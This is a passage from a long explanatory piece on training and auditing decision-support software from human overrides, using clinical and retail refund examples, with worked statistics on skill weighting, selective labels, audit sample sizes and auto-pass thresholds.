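Acceptances are the least informative responses, because a clinician may accept a recommendation without evaluating it. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95 per cent of the recommendations she sees. They also estimate that a clinician with 200 chronic patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, and count this volume as an advantage. That is roughly 80 to 120 each working day, on top of seeing patients, and at that rate many acceptances would probably mean very little.

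A rejection gives a full comparison if the system also records what the person did instead. A modification can reveal even more. If the software proposes refunding $40 and the clerk refunds $30, the proposal was nearly right but too high. This works only where the options lie on a scale, as doses and prices do, and not where they are separate actions, such as issuing a refund or filing a safety report.

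Corrections are also often wrong. At the error rates given earlier, the larger retailer's clerks make about 74 overrides a day. About 18 of these replace a proposal that was right, and about 11 replace a wrong proposal with another wrong decision. The other 45, or 60 per cent, end in the right decision, against 97 per cent of acceptances. A model that copied every override would therefore copy a wrong decision two times in five. A supervisor should check at least a sample of the overrides before anyone trains a model on them.

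Verifiers can be inconsistent too. Airbnb's reviewers found staff who marked one reply as better and then sent the other. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the replies that staff clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for citing the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they trained only on preferred replies that staff had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. Other models produced the helpfulness scores, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the results are a reason to give more weight to what verifiers do than to what they say they prefer.

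### Five causes of an override

Singh and colleagues sort overrides by cause because each cause calls for a change to a different part of the system.

| Cause | Clinical example | Refund-desk example | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Patient says she has stopped taking a medicine; her chart doesn't mention it | Customer says by phone that the kettle sparked | The inputs: add the missing fact |
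| Judgment | Internist sees a high potassium result and decides against a drug | Clerk thinks the damage too slight for a refund | The estimated value of the recommendation |
| Workflow | No time to explain a new drug at this visit | Label printer is broken, so the clerk waits | Nothing: leave the case out of training |
| Protocol | Clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Manager has suspended replacements during stocktaking | The system's information about local rules |
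| Capability | Nurse has never started this drug, so refers the patient | New clerk refers every safety report | The estimate of the person's skill; offer help |

Only a disagreement of judgment is direct evidence that the recommendation was poor. If the retailer trained the software on all five kinds alike, a broken printer would lead it to propose fewer replacements.

Clinicians do not usually label their overrides by cause, so Singh and colleagues propose a classifier that infers it. The classifier would use what the clinician did instead, her past overrides, what skilled colleagues did with the same recommendation, and any reason she entered. It would give a probability for each cause, because many overrides fit more than one. It would also depend on the same estimates of value and skill that it helps update, and the researchers concede that they have not established whether all three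 would stabilize. A refund desk can avoid much of this difficulty by asking the clerk, "Did you rely on anything that isn't on this screen?"

### Weighting an override by skill

The framework assigns each action a value, *R*, for a particular patient. It also gives each clinician a skill score, κ (kappa), from 0 to 1, which can differ between areas of medicine. If the system recommends *r* and the alternative is *a*′, the probability that the clinician prefers the alternative is

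P(*a*′ over *r*) = σ(β(κ) × [*R*(*a*′) − *R*(*r*)]), where β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50 per cent for 0, 73 per cent for 1 and 95 per cent for 3. The better the alternative is, the more likely the clinician is to choose it, and a skilled clinician's choices follow the difference in value more closely. Suppose the alternative is better by 1, β₀ is 0.5 and β₁ is 2.5. A clinician with a skill of 1 chooses the alternative 95 per cent of the time, and one with a skill of 0.2 chooses it 73 per cent of the time.

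Training works backwards from the choices. It adjusts the values until they make the recorded choices as likely as possible, and it counts each choice more heavily if the clinician is more skilled. Since nobody knows the skills in advance, the method alternates between two estimates:

1. Hold the values fixed, and estimate each clinician's skill from how well the values predict her choices.
2. Hold the skills fixed, and update the values, giving skilled clinicians more weight.
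3. Repeat both steps as new choices arrive.

Singh and colleagues let the value depend on the organisation's payment contract as well as on the patient. A contract that pays for every visit rewards referral, while one that pays for results rewards early treatment. Including the contract may explain clinicians' behaviour better, but *R* then mixes the patient's benefit with the organisation's income.

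### How a sound recommendation can disappear

The paper's main example is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that guidelines recommend for heart failure. The software recommends starting it, and many clinicians refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. Singh and colleagues imagine override rates of 15 per cent among experienced internists, 55 per cent among mid-career nurse practitioners and 80 per cent among early-career nurse practitioners, with a pooled rate of 55 per cent. The group sizes below are one invented combination that fits those rates.

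| Group | Clinicians | Recommendations | Overrides | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced internists | 10 | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Mid-career nurse practitioners | 24 | 2,400 | 1,320 | 55% |
| Early-career nurse practitioners | 16 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 80% |
| All | 50 | 5,000 | 2,750 | 55% |

If a model counts every response equally, most of the evidence favours referral, so it may stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias", in which the system drops correct but difficult recommendations because many recipients lack the skill to carry them out. They would instead use the internists' 15 per cent as the best guide to how often the recommendation is wrong, and the rise from 15 to 80 per cent to decide who needs help, such as a display of the patient's kidney and potassium results with a dosing schedule.

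Weighting does not guarantee this result. Suppose the three groups have skills of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and each response counts in proportion to β. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, the weighted override rate falls to 46 per cent and the system keeps the recommendation. With β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0.5, the rate is 53 per cent and the system still drops it. The paper calls the framework "robust to suppression bias by construction" but gives no values for β₀ and β₁.

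The example also assumes that the right action is the same whoever carries it out. If a nurse practitioner has never started the drug and has nobody to ask, referral may be the safer choice for her patient. Similarly, whether a trainee at the shop was wrong to refer a safety report depends on whether she had the checklist that would have let her handle it.

### Where the remedy can fail

The most serious difficulty is that the method measures skill by agreement with its own values. If a clinician's skill is the share of her choices that agree with the current values, and each response is weighted by that skill, the same 5,000 responses support opposite conclusions depending on the system's starting values.

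| Starting assumption | Skill of internists, mid-career and early-career nurses | Weighted override rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the drug is better | 0.85, 0.45, 0.20 | 43% | Recommendation stays |
| Referral is better | 0.15, 0.55, 0.80 | 64% | Recommendation goes |

If the system starts from the pooled majority, the least experienced clinicians look the most skilled, which reinforces the error. Singh and colleagues would start from clinical guidelines and proxies for skill such as credentials and experience, which leads to the top row. But then the answer depends largely on the guideline, and experts who rightly disagree with it look unskilled. A clinician who accepts 95 per cent of recommendations without thinking would have a skill of 0.95 in the top row, higher than the internists.

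This problem had already come up in research on reward learning, in which a system infers what people value from their choices. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) modelled teachers whose reliability varies by topic and is unknown to the system, so Singh and colleagues' claim to be the first to separate competence from preference seems too strong. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) avoids the circularity by assuming that each teacher's reliability is known. A shop can come close to knowing a clerk's reliability by planting errors, because it knows the right answers independently of the model. A clerk who catches 18 of 20 planted errors and seldom rejects good proposals has shown skill that doesn't depend on agreeing with the software. When the shop has little evidence, it should assume less skill, because *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*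 (2022) found that overestimating a person's reliability is particularly harmful.

Planted errors help less when the experts share a bias. If every senior clerk learned from the same manager to refuse clearance items that the policy covers, giving those clerks more weight makes the software learn the mistake sooner. The supervisor who sets the right answers may have learned from that manager too. Singh and colleagues recommend comparing the model with outside guidelines and other sites.

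Once the system stops showing a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it. Singh and colleagues imagine an organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The system learns to recommend fewer referrals, and the few patients who need a referral get worse, but nobody connects their decline to the missing recommendation. The usual measures still look good because override rates are low and the model's estimates are stable.

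Prepared alternates give the refund desk some protection. If the software stops proposing replacement, the clerk can still pick it from the list, and her choice goes into the record. But she will do so only if she notices the proposal is wrong. The shop should also show a few low-rated proposals at random, as Singh and colleagues suggest, and have someone read a monthly list of the proposals the software has stopped making.

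### Checking against outcomes

Singh and colleagues' main safeguard is to test the model on cases it wasn't trained on, where the patient's later outcome is known. If the actions it favours are associated with worse outcomes, the team rejects the model and restarts the training with stronger assumptions about skill. The training doesn't use outcomes, so the check is independent of the clinicians' preferences.

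The record is still easy to misread. Suppose 5 per cent of mild patients and 25 per cent of severe ones go to hospital, whichever action the clinician takes. Clinicians start the drug for 80 mild and 20 severe patients, and refer 20 mild and 80 severe ones. Nine of the 100 patients started on the drug go to hospital, compared with 21 of the 100 referred, so referral looks more than twice as dangerous although it made no difference. Comparing patients of equal severity would remove the error, but only if the record includes severity. Singh and colleagues name several statistical methods for making such comparisons fair, such as matching similar patients, and call them a requirement. None of these methods can fully correct for a cause that nobody measured.

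Outcomes can also be missing from the records. Patients change insurers or get care elsewhere, and records capture a hospital stay much better than a slow decline. At the refund desk, a customer who accepts a wrong refusal and never returns leaves the same record as a satisfied customer. The outcomes of options nobody chose are always missing.

The paper reports no validation of the framework, its override rates are illustrative, and Singh and colleagues say they will report tests separately. They work at Altitude, a company that developed the ideas while running a clinical system, and they argue that whoever starts collecting overrides first gains a growing advantage. The five causes are useful for reading a log of overrides, but the claim that alternating estimates will find the right values needs evidence.

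### Retraining on edits

Retraining changes the model's parameters, so what it learns can affect every later proposal. The Airbnb pilot is the best evidence from a working service. After the software was trained on the staff's annotations, it found 70.8 per cent of relevant documents, up from 63.4 per cent, and the share of correct replies rose from 85.1 to 88.2 per cent. Training on annotations made outside live work produced about half of each gain, raising the two figures to 67.0 and 86.8 per cent. The pilot was short, and the company evaluated its own product.

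In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to train a model on edits to a draft. The model can learn to reproduce the edited text, to prefer it to the original, or to reduce the amount of editing needed. They analysed all three mathematically and tested the first two, alone and combined, on summaries and emails. Another language model played the user, fixing every fault in a draft in some of the training data and only some faults in the rest. The table gives the average amount of editing that new drafts needed, relative to their length.

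| Training | Summaries, all faults fixed | Summaries, some fixed | Emails, all faults fixed | Emails, some fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reproduce the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer it to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Reproducing the edits worked well for summaries when the user fixed everything, but barely worked when the user stopped halfway, because the model learned to write half-corrected text. Learning preferences handled partial edits better, but in one setting it produced drafts that needed more editing than an untrained model's. Combining the two was by far the best method for summaries, but nearly useless for emails with partial edits. A team therefore can't choose a method in advance and has to try several, counting the edits users make after each.

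A model can also lose old skills as it learns new ones. Zhao and colleagues found that training on a mixture of old and new annotations, rather than new ones alone, made the top search results 8 per cent more precise on old cases and, perhaps surprisingly, 4 per cent more precise on recent ones. The retailer should keep a varied store of old cases and include some in every round of training.

Retraining can also make the system cheaper to run. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes how NVIDIA improved an internal assistant that serves over 30,000 employees. A retrained model about a ninth the size of the old one routed questions with 96 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent less delay.

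### Retrieving past corrections or rewriting the instructions

A language model can also use corrections without changing its parameters. When a new request arrives, the software can search for similar past cases and add them to the model's prompt. Someone can also condense the corrections into written advice that the model receives every time. For a request about a worn pan, the search might find the scorched pan and the pan with the bad rivet. The written advice might be "check whether a fault caused the damage before refusing worn goods".

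Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, using six language models on seven tasks. After each practice question, the model received the right answer and wrote a critique of its own answer. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over the same models without help.

| What the model receives | Gain |
|---|---|
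| Five similar past questions with the right answers | 3.5 points |
| The same, with critiques | 7.6 points |
| Written advice distilled from all the critiques | 3.7 points |
| Similar questions with critiques, plus the advice | 8.1 points |

Explanations roughly doubled the value of past cases, which is a good reason to record why a clerk overrode a proposal. The results varied widely, though. One model's accuracy on a ranking task fell from 58 to 34 per cent when it received similar questions without critiques. All six models gained little on medical statements, where the facts behind one answer rarely help with another. The critiques came from models that already had the right answer, so clerks' hurried notes may help less.

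Elaborate ways of storing feedback seem to add little. In *MemoryBench*, Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave systems logs of simulated user feedback on tasks from 11 datasets. None of the three specialised memory systems tested consistently beat a plain search through the logs. On tasks with short inputs and long answers, the model with no memory did best. More feedback did not reliably improve performance, which rose and fell as feedback accumulated, especially on legal and academic tasks.

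### Corrections that break other cases

An average can improve while some cases get worse, so *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how often stored lessons turn failures into successes and how often they turn successes into failures. The lessons came from AI agents' own earlier attempts. When agents reran tasks they normally solved, they failed 9.7 per cent of them even without lessons, because their behaviour varies. A team that doesn't measure this baseline failure rate will blame corrections for failures that would have happened anyway.

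Some of an agent's failures come from its stored lessons. Lee and colleagues examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without help, and used a language model to judge the causes, which attributed 52 per cent of the failures to a stored lesson. Most often the lesson was wrong. In other cases the lesson was sound, but the agent misused it or applied it where it didn't fit. When the researchers linked each lesson to the attempt it came from and told the agent to check doubtful ones, the rate of new failures fell from 6.5 to 4.5 per cent and average performance rose from 87.0 to 90.2. These lessons did not come from human corrections, but a store of clerks' corrections could go wrong in the same ways.

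*MemDev-Bench* (2026) found similar problems in programming. Researchers read failed attempts at 76 tasks that agents had reliably solved without memory, and identified 115 failures that memory had visibly shaped. Agents tended to treat an old fix as the solution instead of checking whether it fit the current task. Some applied it to the wrong component, and others stuck with it despite evidence against it.

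Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, built a system that answers questions about 159 records of cancer trials. They simulated expert corrections on 299 questions, and the system turned the corrections into 24 small, reusable programs. On 1,201 new questions, the F1 score for the values it derived rose from 77.9 to 84.9. Scores on questions about dosing schedules rose from 21 to 93.

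Scores rose by more than a point on ten of the 31 kinds of question, hardly changed on 20, and fell from 100 to 5.9 on one, which covered anti-VEGF drugs (drugs that block the growth of blood vessels). The score fell because, after the corrections, the system reused a program written for a related kind of question. Only 17 questions were about these drugs, so the drop barely changed the average. Roy Choudhury and colleagues concluded that an expert must approve each learned rule.

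Storing the conditions with the correction can prevent some of this. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives the example of a database query for people aged at least 18 that wrongly leaves out those who are exactly 18. The stored correction includes the condition that 18 itself counts, so a later query for people strictly above 18 should stay unchanged. A separate selector can also select no stored correction. A clerk's correction about late returns should likewise include the condition "faulty goods", or the software may apply it to every late return.

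### When to write a rule instead

An explicit exception rule is better when somebody can state the condition and the answer must be the same every time. One smoking toaster is enough to justify a rule, but retraining on a single case may change nothing, and retrieval helps only if the search finds the case and the model follows it. A supervisor can also read the rule, test it and show it to a customer who asks the reason for a decision.

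Rules are also easier to update when the refund window changes. With retrieval, someone has to find and remove every past correction that reflects the old window. Retraining builds those corrections into the model's parameters, where the shop can't delete them individually.

Retraining suits patterns that people recognise but can't define, such as whether a scratch came from the factory or from use, provided there are enough examples. Airbnb had over 5,000 annotated cases, and Misra and colleagues used 10,000 or 20,000 edits for each task. The larger retailer makes about 27,000 overrides a year and could try retraining once supervisors have checked the labels. The small shop makes about 1,400, and fewer than half of those lead to the right decision. It would do better to write rules for the exceptions it can define and, for judgement calls such as half refunds, to show the model similar past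 cases with their reasons.

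## Auditing accepted cases and deciding how much to check

New rules and retraining should reduce the number of wrong proposals, but a manager can't tell from the override rate alone whether the process works. She is likely to look at that rate first to see whether wrong proposals have fallen, because the software already logs it.

### Why a falling override rate can mislead

Clerks at the small shop override 115 of 1,000 proposals a month. Suppose that a year later they override only 76. The software may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped checking the proposals.

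| | A year ago | Software improved | Clerks stopped looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Overrides | 115 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 30 | 12 | 60 |

The override rate is the same in the last two columns, but five times as many wrong proposals go out in one as in the other.

A high or rising correction rate is just as ambiguous. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) warns that experts examine high-stakes cases more closely, so they may override more of them even if the machine performs no worse on those cases. For the same reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the correction rate.

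A reviewer's visible effort is a poor substitute for auditing the cases they accept. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others.

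### Six measures and how to estimate them

| Measure | Calculation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among accepted cases | Errors found ÷ acceptances audited | Random audit of acceptances |
| Detection rate, *d* | Errors caught ÷ (errors caught + errors missed) | Supervisor's review of overrides, plus the audit |
| False rejection rate, *f* | Right proposals rejected ÷ all right proposals | The same |
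| Share of overrides served by an alternate | Overrides using an alternate ÷ all overrides | Log |
| Repeat exceptions | Errors whose cause already has a correction ÷ all confirmed errors | Causes noted in audits and overrides |
| Time per case | Median time from opening a case to deciding it | Screen timestamps |

The larger retailer's clerks accept about 926 proposals a day. Suppose auditors check 300 of these acceptances, drawn at random over several days, and find eight errors, or 2.7 per cent. That implies about 25 missed errors a day. If a review of overrides shows that clerks catch 56 a day, the detection rate is 56 / (56 + 25), or 69 per cent. With only eight errors found, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 54 to 84 per cent. The estimate is still useful because that whole range is above the break-even point of 48 per cent given by the cost formula. Planted errors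 provide a second estimate.

Clerks may pick an alternate that doesn't fit just to avoid typing, which inflates the share of overrides resolved with an alternate. A supervisor should therefore also check whether a sample of the chosen alternates were right. A high share of repeat exceptions means that corrections are not reaching the software or are too narrow.

The manager should time acceptances and overrides separately. If clerks accept most proposals within three seconds, they can't be reading the letters. But she shouldn't make speed a target, since Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting output quickly.

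*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a similar list for software that reads financial documents, but the paper is theoretical and measures none of the items. Its list also includes how often two reviewers agree, which limits what any audit can show. If two supervisors reach different decisions on 5 per cent of requests, an audit can't establish that the error rate is below 1 per cent until they settle what the policy requires.

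### Outcomes that nobody sees

Comparing how accepted and overridden cases turned out usually can't replace an audit, because the shop sees only the outcome of the option it took. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the standard example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases him.

Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 claims in a month for parcels that never arrived, and the software proposes paying them all. Clerks pay 900 and refuse 100 as suspected fraud. The courier investigates only the paid claims and finds that 18 were false. The retailer doesn't know how many of the refused claims were false, so the share of the software's proposals that were wrong could be anywhere from 1.8 per cent, if all 100 were honest, to 11.8 per cent, if none were. The retailer therefore can't tell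 whether the clerks' refusals helped.

A model that learns from the paid claims has the same problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model estimates what happens in the cases a person selected, not in all cases. At the retailer, it would learn how common fraud is among claims that clerks found convincing.

Adjusting for recorded differences between paid and refused claims helps only if the record contains what the clerks relied on. If a clerk refused a claim because the customer contradicted himself on the phone, and nobody wrote that down, no adjustment can allow for it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers for this situation. It gets a single answer only by assuming that the recorded facts account for the selection and that every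 kind of case has some chance of revealing its outcome.

### Random audits, blind reviews and random assignment

In a random audit, a supervisor decides a sample of accepted cases again. She judges each proposal against the retailer's policy, so she doesn't need to know the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing agreements this way to catch rubber-stamping. If each audited case costs $3 of a supervisor's time, 40 a day cost $120. But she usually has the same papers as the clerk, and these may not show whether the parcel arrived.

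She may also be inclined to agree with a decision that the software and a clerk have both approved. A blind second review hides the proposal and the clerk's decision from her. It takes longer because she has to work out the case from the beginning and someone has to settle any disagreement. The retailer can test whether the extra time is worthwhile by making half its audits blind. If auditors find errors in 4 per cent of the blind audits and 2.5 per cent of the others, those who see the earlier decision are probably missing some errors.

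Random assignment can reveal outcomes that an audit can't. The retailer could pay 20 of the 100 suspicious claims, chosen at random, and let the courier investigate. If 12 turn out to be false, about 60 per cent of the clerks' refusals were justified, although with only 20 claims the true figure could be from 36 to 81 per cent. At $40 each, the 12 false claims would cost $480. The payment company Stripe faces the same problem when it blocks card payments. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes how adding randomness to a live system lets a company evaluate its current model correctly and collect unbiased data to train the next one.

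Randomising decisions is safe only where a mistake does little harm and the organisation itself bears that harm. A retailer can pay some doubtful claims at random because only the retailer loses money, but refusing claims at random would harm customers whose claims are honest. No organisation should randomise its response to a safety hazard, such as a report of a smoking toaster.

A cheaper method is to assign cases to clerks at random and use the differences in how lenient the clerks are. Some courts assign cases to judges this way, and *Man and machine* (2026) describes how researchers use the differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient clerk pays 95 of every 100 claims and a strict one pays 85. The software rejects the ten riskiest of the lenient clerk's 95 and would pay the other 85. The retailer already knows how many of those 85 were false and can compare that number with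 the number of false claims among the strict clerk's 85. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), researchers used this technique, called contraction, to show that algorithms could outperform some judges. The technique adds no wrong decisions, but it can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient clerk.

### How many clean cases are enough

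If auditors check *n* random cases and the true error rate is *p*, the chance that they find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When they find none, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, which is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and reminded them that a complication nobody has seen yet can still happen.

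300 audited cases with no errors support an error rate below 1 per cent, and the exact minimum is 299. If the auditors find errors, they need a larger sample to support the same limit.

| Errors found | Cases needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

These figures assume that auditors notice every error. If they catch only 70 per cent, a true error rate of 1 per cent looks like 0.7 per cent, and the retailer needs about 430 clean cases. It can estimate the auditors' detection rate by planting errors in their sample too.

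If the retailer auto-passes 800 requests a day and audits 5 per cent of them, it audits 40 a day. It reaches 300 audited cases on the eighth day and 430 on the eleventh.

The same arithmetic gives the number of audits needed to be likely to find at least one error. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking whether people understand research that AI has done for them, calculates that 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure if a quarter of cases fail. Errors at a refund desk are rarer. At the small shop, 30 of 885 acceptances are wrong, so the manager needs 67 audits for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

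Managers can misuse the 3/*n* rule by treating the upper limit as the likely error rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that this may distort later cost calculations. After 300 clean cases, the upper limit is 1 per cent, which would mean a loss of $320 a day on 800 requests. Two standard methods that assume no prior knowledge give average error rates of 0.33 and 0.17 per cent, or losses of about $106 and $53 a day. The paper recommends using what is already known, such as the error rate for similar requests, instead of choosing a pessimistic number to be safe.

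Repeated testing also weakens the result. If a manager keeps auditing until she gets a run of 300 clean cases, she will eventually get one even if the error rate is 5 per cent, so she should fix the sample size in advance. If she tests ten types of request, all with error rates just above 1 per cent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Requiring 528 clean cases for each type reduces that chance to about 5 per cent.

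### Allowing auto-pass for one type of case

The laboratory that used Labwizard eventually passed most of its reports automatically. The retailer's refund desk can also work towards passing a high share of its decisions automatically, but it should test each type of request separately, because a low average error rate can hide a type that the machine often gets wrong.

1. Define the type by facts that the software knows before anyone decides, such as "unused, under $50, returned within 14 days".
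2. Set the highest acceptable error rate. For ordinary requests, the cost formula gives 5.6 per cent, the rate below which a 50-cent check costs more than it saves. Use a lower limit where mistakes cost more.
3. While clerks still check everything, have supervisors blindly decide a random sample of all requests of this type, including those that clerks overrode.
4. Allow auto-pass if the upper limit from this sample is below the acceptable rate.
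5. Keep auditing a random 5 per cent of the requests that pass.

In step 3, the supervisors must include overridden requests because auto-pass removes the clerk who would have overridden them. At the small shop, 3.4 per cent of acceptances are wrong, but 10 per cent of proposals are. A manager who looked only at acceptances would think the software's error rate was about a third of what it is.

The amount of checking needed depends heavily on the acceptable error rate. Only 52 cases with no errors are needed to support a rate below 5.6 per cent. Even eight errors in 300 cases would be acceptable, since the upper limit would be about 4.8 per cent.

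The retailer should limit its audits, because they use up the time that auto-pass saves. Leaving 800 requests unchecked saves $400 a day. Auditing 5 per cent of them costs $120, but auditing 20 per cent would cost $480, more than checking them all. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, found a similar trade-off in simulated audits of past online payments. People had to review 27.0 per cent of all transactions at an audit rate of 5 per cent, 23.2 per cent at a rate of 10, 29.5 per cent at 20 and 37.6 per cent at 30. At 5 per cent, the audits produced too little evidence to justify much automation, and above 10 per cent, the audits became the main burden.

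### When to restore full checks

An audit describes past cases, and the software's error rate may have changed since. Deng proves that past audits cannot guarantee today's error rate unless we assume a limit on how fast it can change. Deng's method therefore subtracts an allowance for change from the acceptable error rate. With an acceptable rate of 1 per cent and an allowance of 0.25 percentage points, the retailer would need 398 clean cases instead of 299. If the allowance were 1 percentage point, no number of clean cases would be enough.

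The manager has to choose the allowance by judgement, and setting it too low is dangerous. In a simulation where the true risk was just above the limit, the method wrongly permitted automation in up to 61 per cent of trials when the allowance was half the correct size, compared with at most about 4 per cent when it was correct.

The retailer also needs written rules, set in advance, for going back to full checks. One rule should be based on the number of errors found in the continuing audit. For example, the retailer could restore full checks on a type as soon as auditors find a fourth error within a batch of 300.

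| True error rate | Chance of restoring checks within one batch |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 3% | 98% |

If all 800 auto-passed requests belonged to this type and the error rate jumped to 3 per cent, auditors would find 1.2 errors a day on average. They would take a little over three days to find four, and by then about 80 wrong decisions would have gone out. A lower trigger would restore checks sooner, but it would also restore them more often when they weren't needed.

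The retailer should restore checks immediately when it changes the model, because audits of the old version provide little evidence about the new one's mistakes. It can reduce the checks again sooner by testing the new version on past requests for which supervisors have already established the right decision. When a policy, supplier or product range changes, the retailer should also restore checks on the types of request affected.

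Someone has to do the restored checks. In Deng's test on European card payments, analysts reviewed 46 per cent of transactions on average, but in at least one period in 20 they had to review everything. An organisation that has cut its staff to match the average workload will not have enough people to follow its own rule in those periods.

### Warnings about unfamiliar values

Counting errors reveals a problem only after mistakes have gone out, but a warning about unfamiliar inputs can stop an individual case beforehand. Compton and three colleagues tested a simple version in 1996, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. For each path through a tree of ripple-down rules, their software recorded the range of each numeric input and the values seen for every other input. It issued a warning if a new case had any value outside that record. If the expert then accepted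 the conclusion, the software added the new value to the record. If the expert corrected it by adding a rule, the software started a separate record for that rule.

At the refund desk, all past orders on one path might have been delivered within the country. The first foreign order on that path would go to a clerk, even if no rule uses the delivery address. The shop would have to exclude order numbers and anything else unique to each request from the check, or every case would trigger a warning.

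The researchers built rule trees from scratch using simulated experts who corrected every error.

| Cases | Errors with a warning | Errors with no warning | False warnings, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests | 92% | 8% | Not compared here |
| Chess endgames | 81% | 19% | 7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 72% | 28% | 14% |

In a more realistic test on the 21,822 thyroid cases, the simulated expert corrected an error only if the software had warned about it. The software was wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases and warned about 86 per cent of these errors, so errors without a warning made up only 0.4 per cent of cases. But it also gave false warnings in about 15 per cent of cases, so only about one warning in seven pointed to a real error.

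An earlier test, using 600 rules built by a human expert, found no missed errors but false warnings in about 40 per cent of cases. Many of the recorded values had nothing to do with the subject of the rules. The expert thought he could easily write rules to suppress the pointless warnings. The researchers proposed a second rule tree for this purpose but had not tested it.

Nearly all the missed thyroid errors involved results that were almost normal. Each value was within the range seen before, but several slightly abnormal values together called for a different conclusion. The same could happen with a refund claim if the software had seen an expensive item, a new address and a customer with three earlier claims separately, but not together. Recording pairs of values would catch more of these combinations but would probably also cause more false warnings.

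The software missed 52 per cent of the thyroid errors when it kept one record for each conclusion instead of each path, because several paths could lead to the same conclusion and their combined ranges were too wide. A shop that keeps one record for all refusals would have the same problem.

These results justify sending unfamiliar cases to a clerk, but not accepting every familiar case without an audit. The shop should also track how often warnings occur. If they rise from 3 to 10 per cent of one type of request within a day, something about the requests has probably changed, and clerks should check every request of that type.

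### Letting audit results move the threshold

Instead of switching checks on and off, the retailer can let each audit slightly change how many cases it checks. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, set a threshold on the machine's confidence. A person checks every case below the threshold and a random share, γ, of the cases above it. The aim is for no more than a chosen share, α, of the machine's errors to escape a check. Each time a check finds an error, the threshold moves by

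η(1 − π − α)/π

Here π is the probability that this case would be checked, which is 1 below the threshold and γ above it, and η controls the step size. Suppose α is 10 per cent, γ is 5 per cent and η is 0.01. An error found below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.001, so people check slightly fewer cases. An error found in a random check above the threshold raises it by 0.17, because each such error represents about 20 errors, 19 of which nobody saw.

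The expected share of errors that escape a check differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/*N*, where *N* is the expected number of errors the machine has made. With these settings, the bound is 120/*N*. The larger retailer's software makes 80 errors a day, so after 30 days the share would be within five percentage points of the target. The small shop has about 100 errors a month, so it would need two years to get the same bound. The guarantee is much weaker if the retailer updates the threshold once a day for a large batch of requests.

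The method needs no assumption about how the cases change. This doesn't contradict Deng's proof, because Gibbs and colleagues guarantee only an average over the whole run, and the method can still let many errors through on a particular day. In their experiments on screening AI responses and labelling text and images, the share of errors that escaped was usually close to the target, and slightly above it in a few cases.

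They also assume that the person checking is always right. If she catches 70 per cent of the errors she checks, she misses 27 per cent of the machine's errors and never sees another 10 per cent, so 37 per cent go uncorrected. The assumed quality of review also affects how much review a system needs. In *READY or Not* (2026), a test of AI agents for businesses, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 per cent raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to 76 per cent. At the 80 per cent rate, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person.

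### Rare errors that do great harm

An average error rate is the wrong test when a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose one auto-passed request in 10,000 reports a dangerous product but the software treats it as an ordinary return, and each mistake of this kind costs the retailer $100,000 on average. The retailer then loses an average of $10 per auto-passed request, 20 times the price of a check. A random sample of 300 has only about a 3 per cent chance of including at least one of these mistakes, so the type would almost certainly pass its audit.

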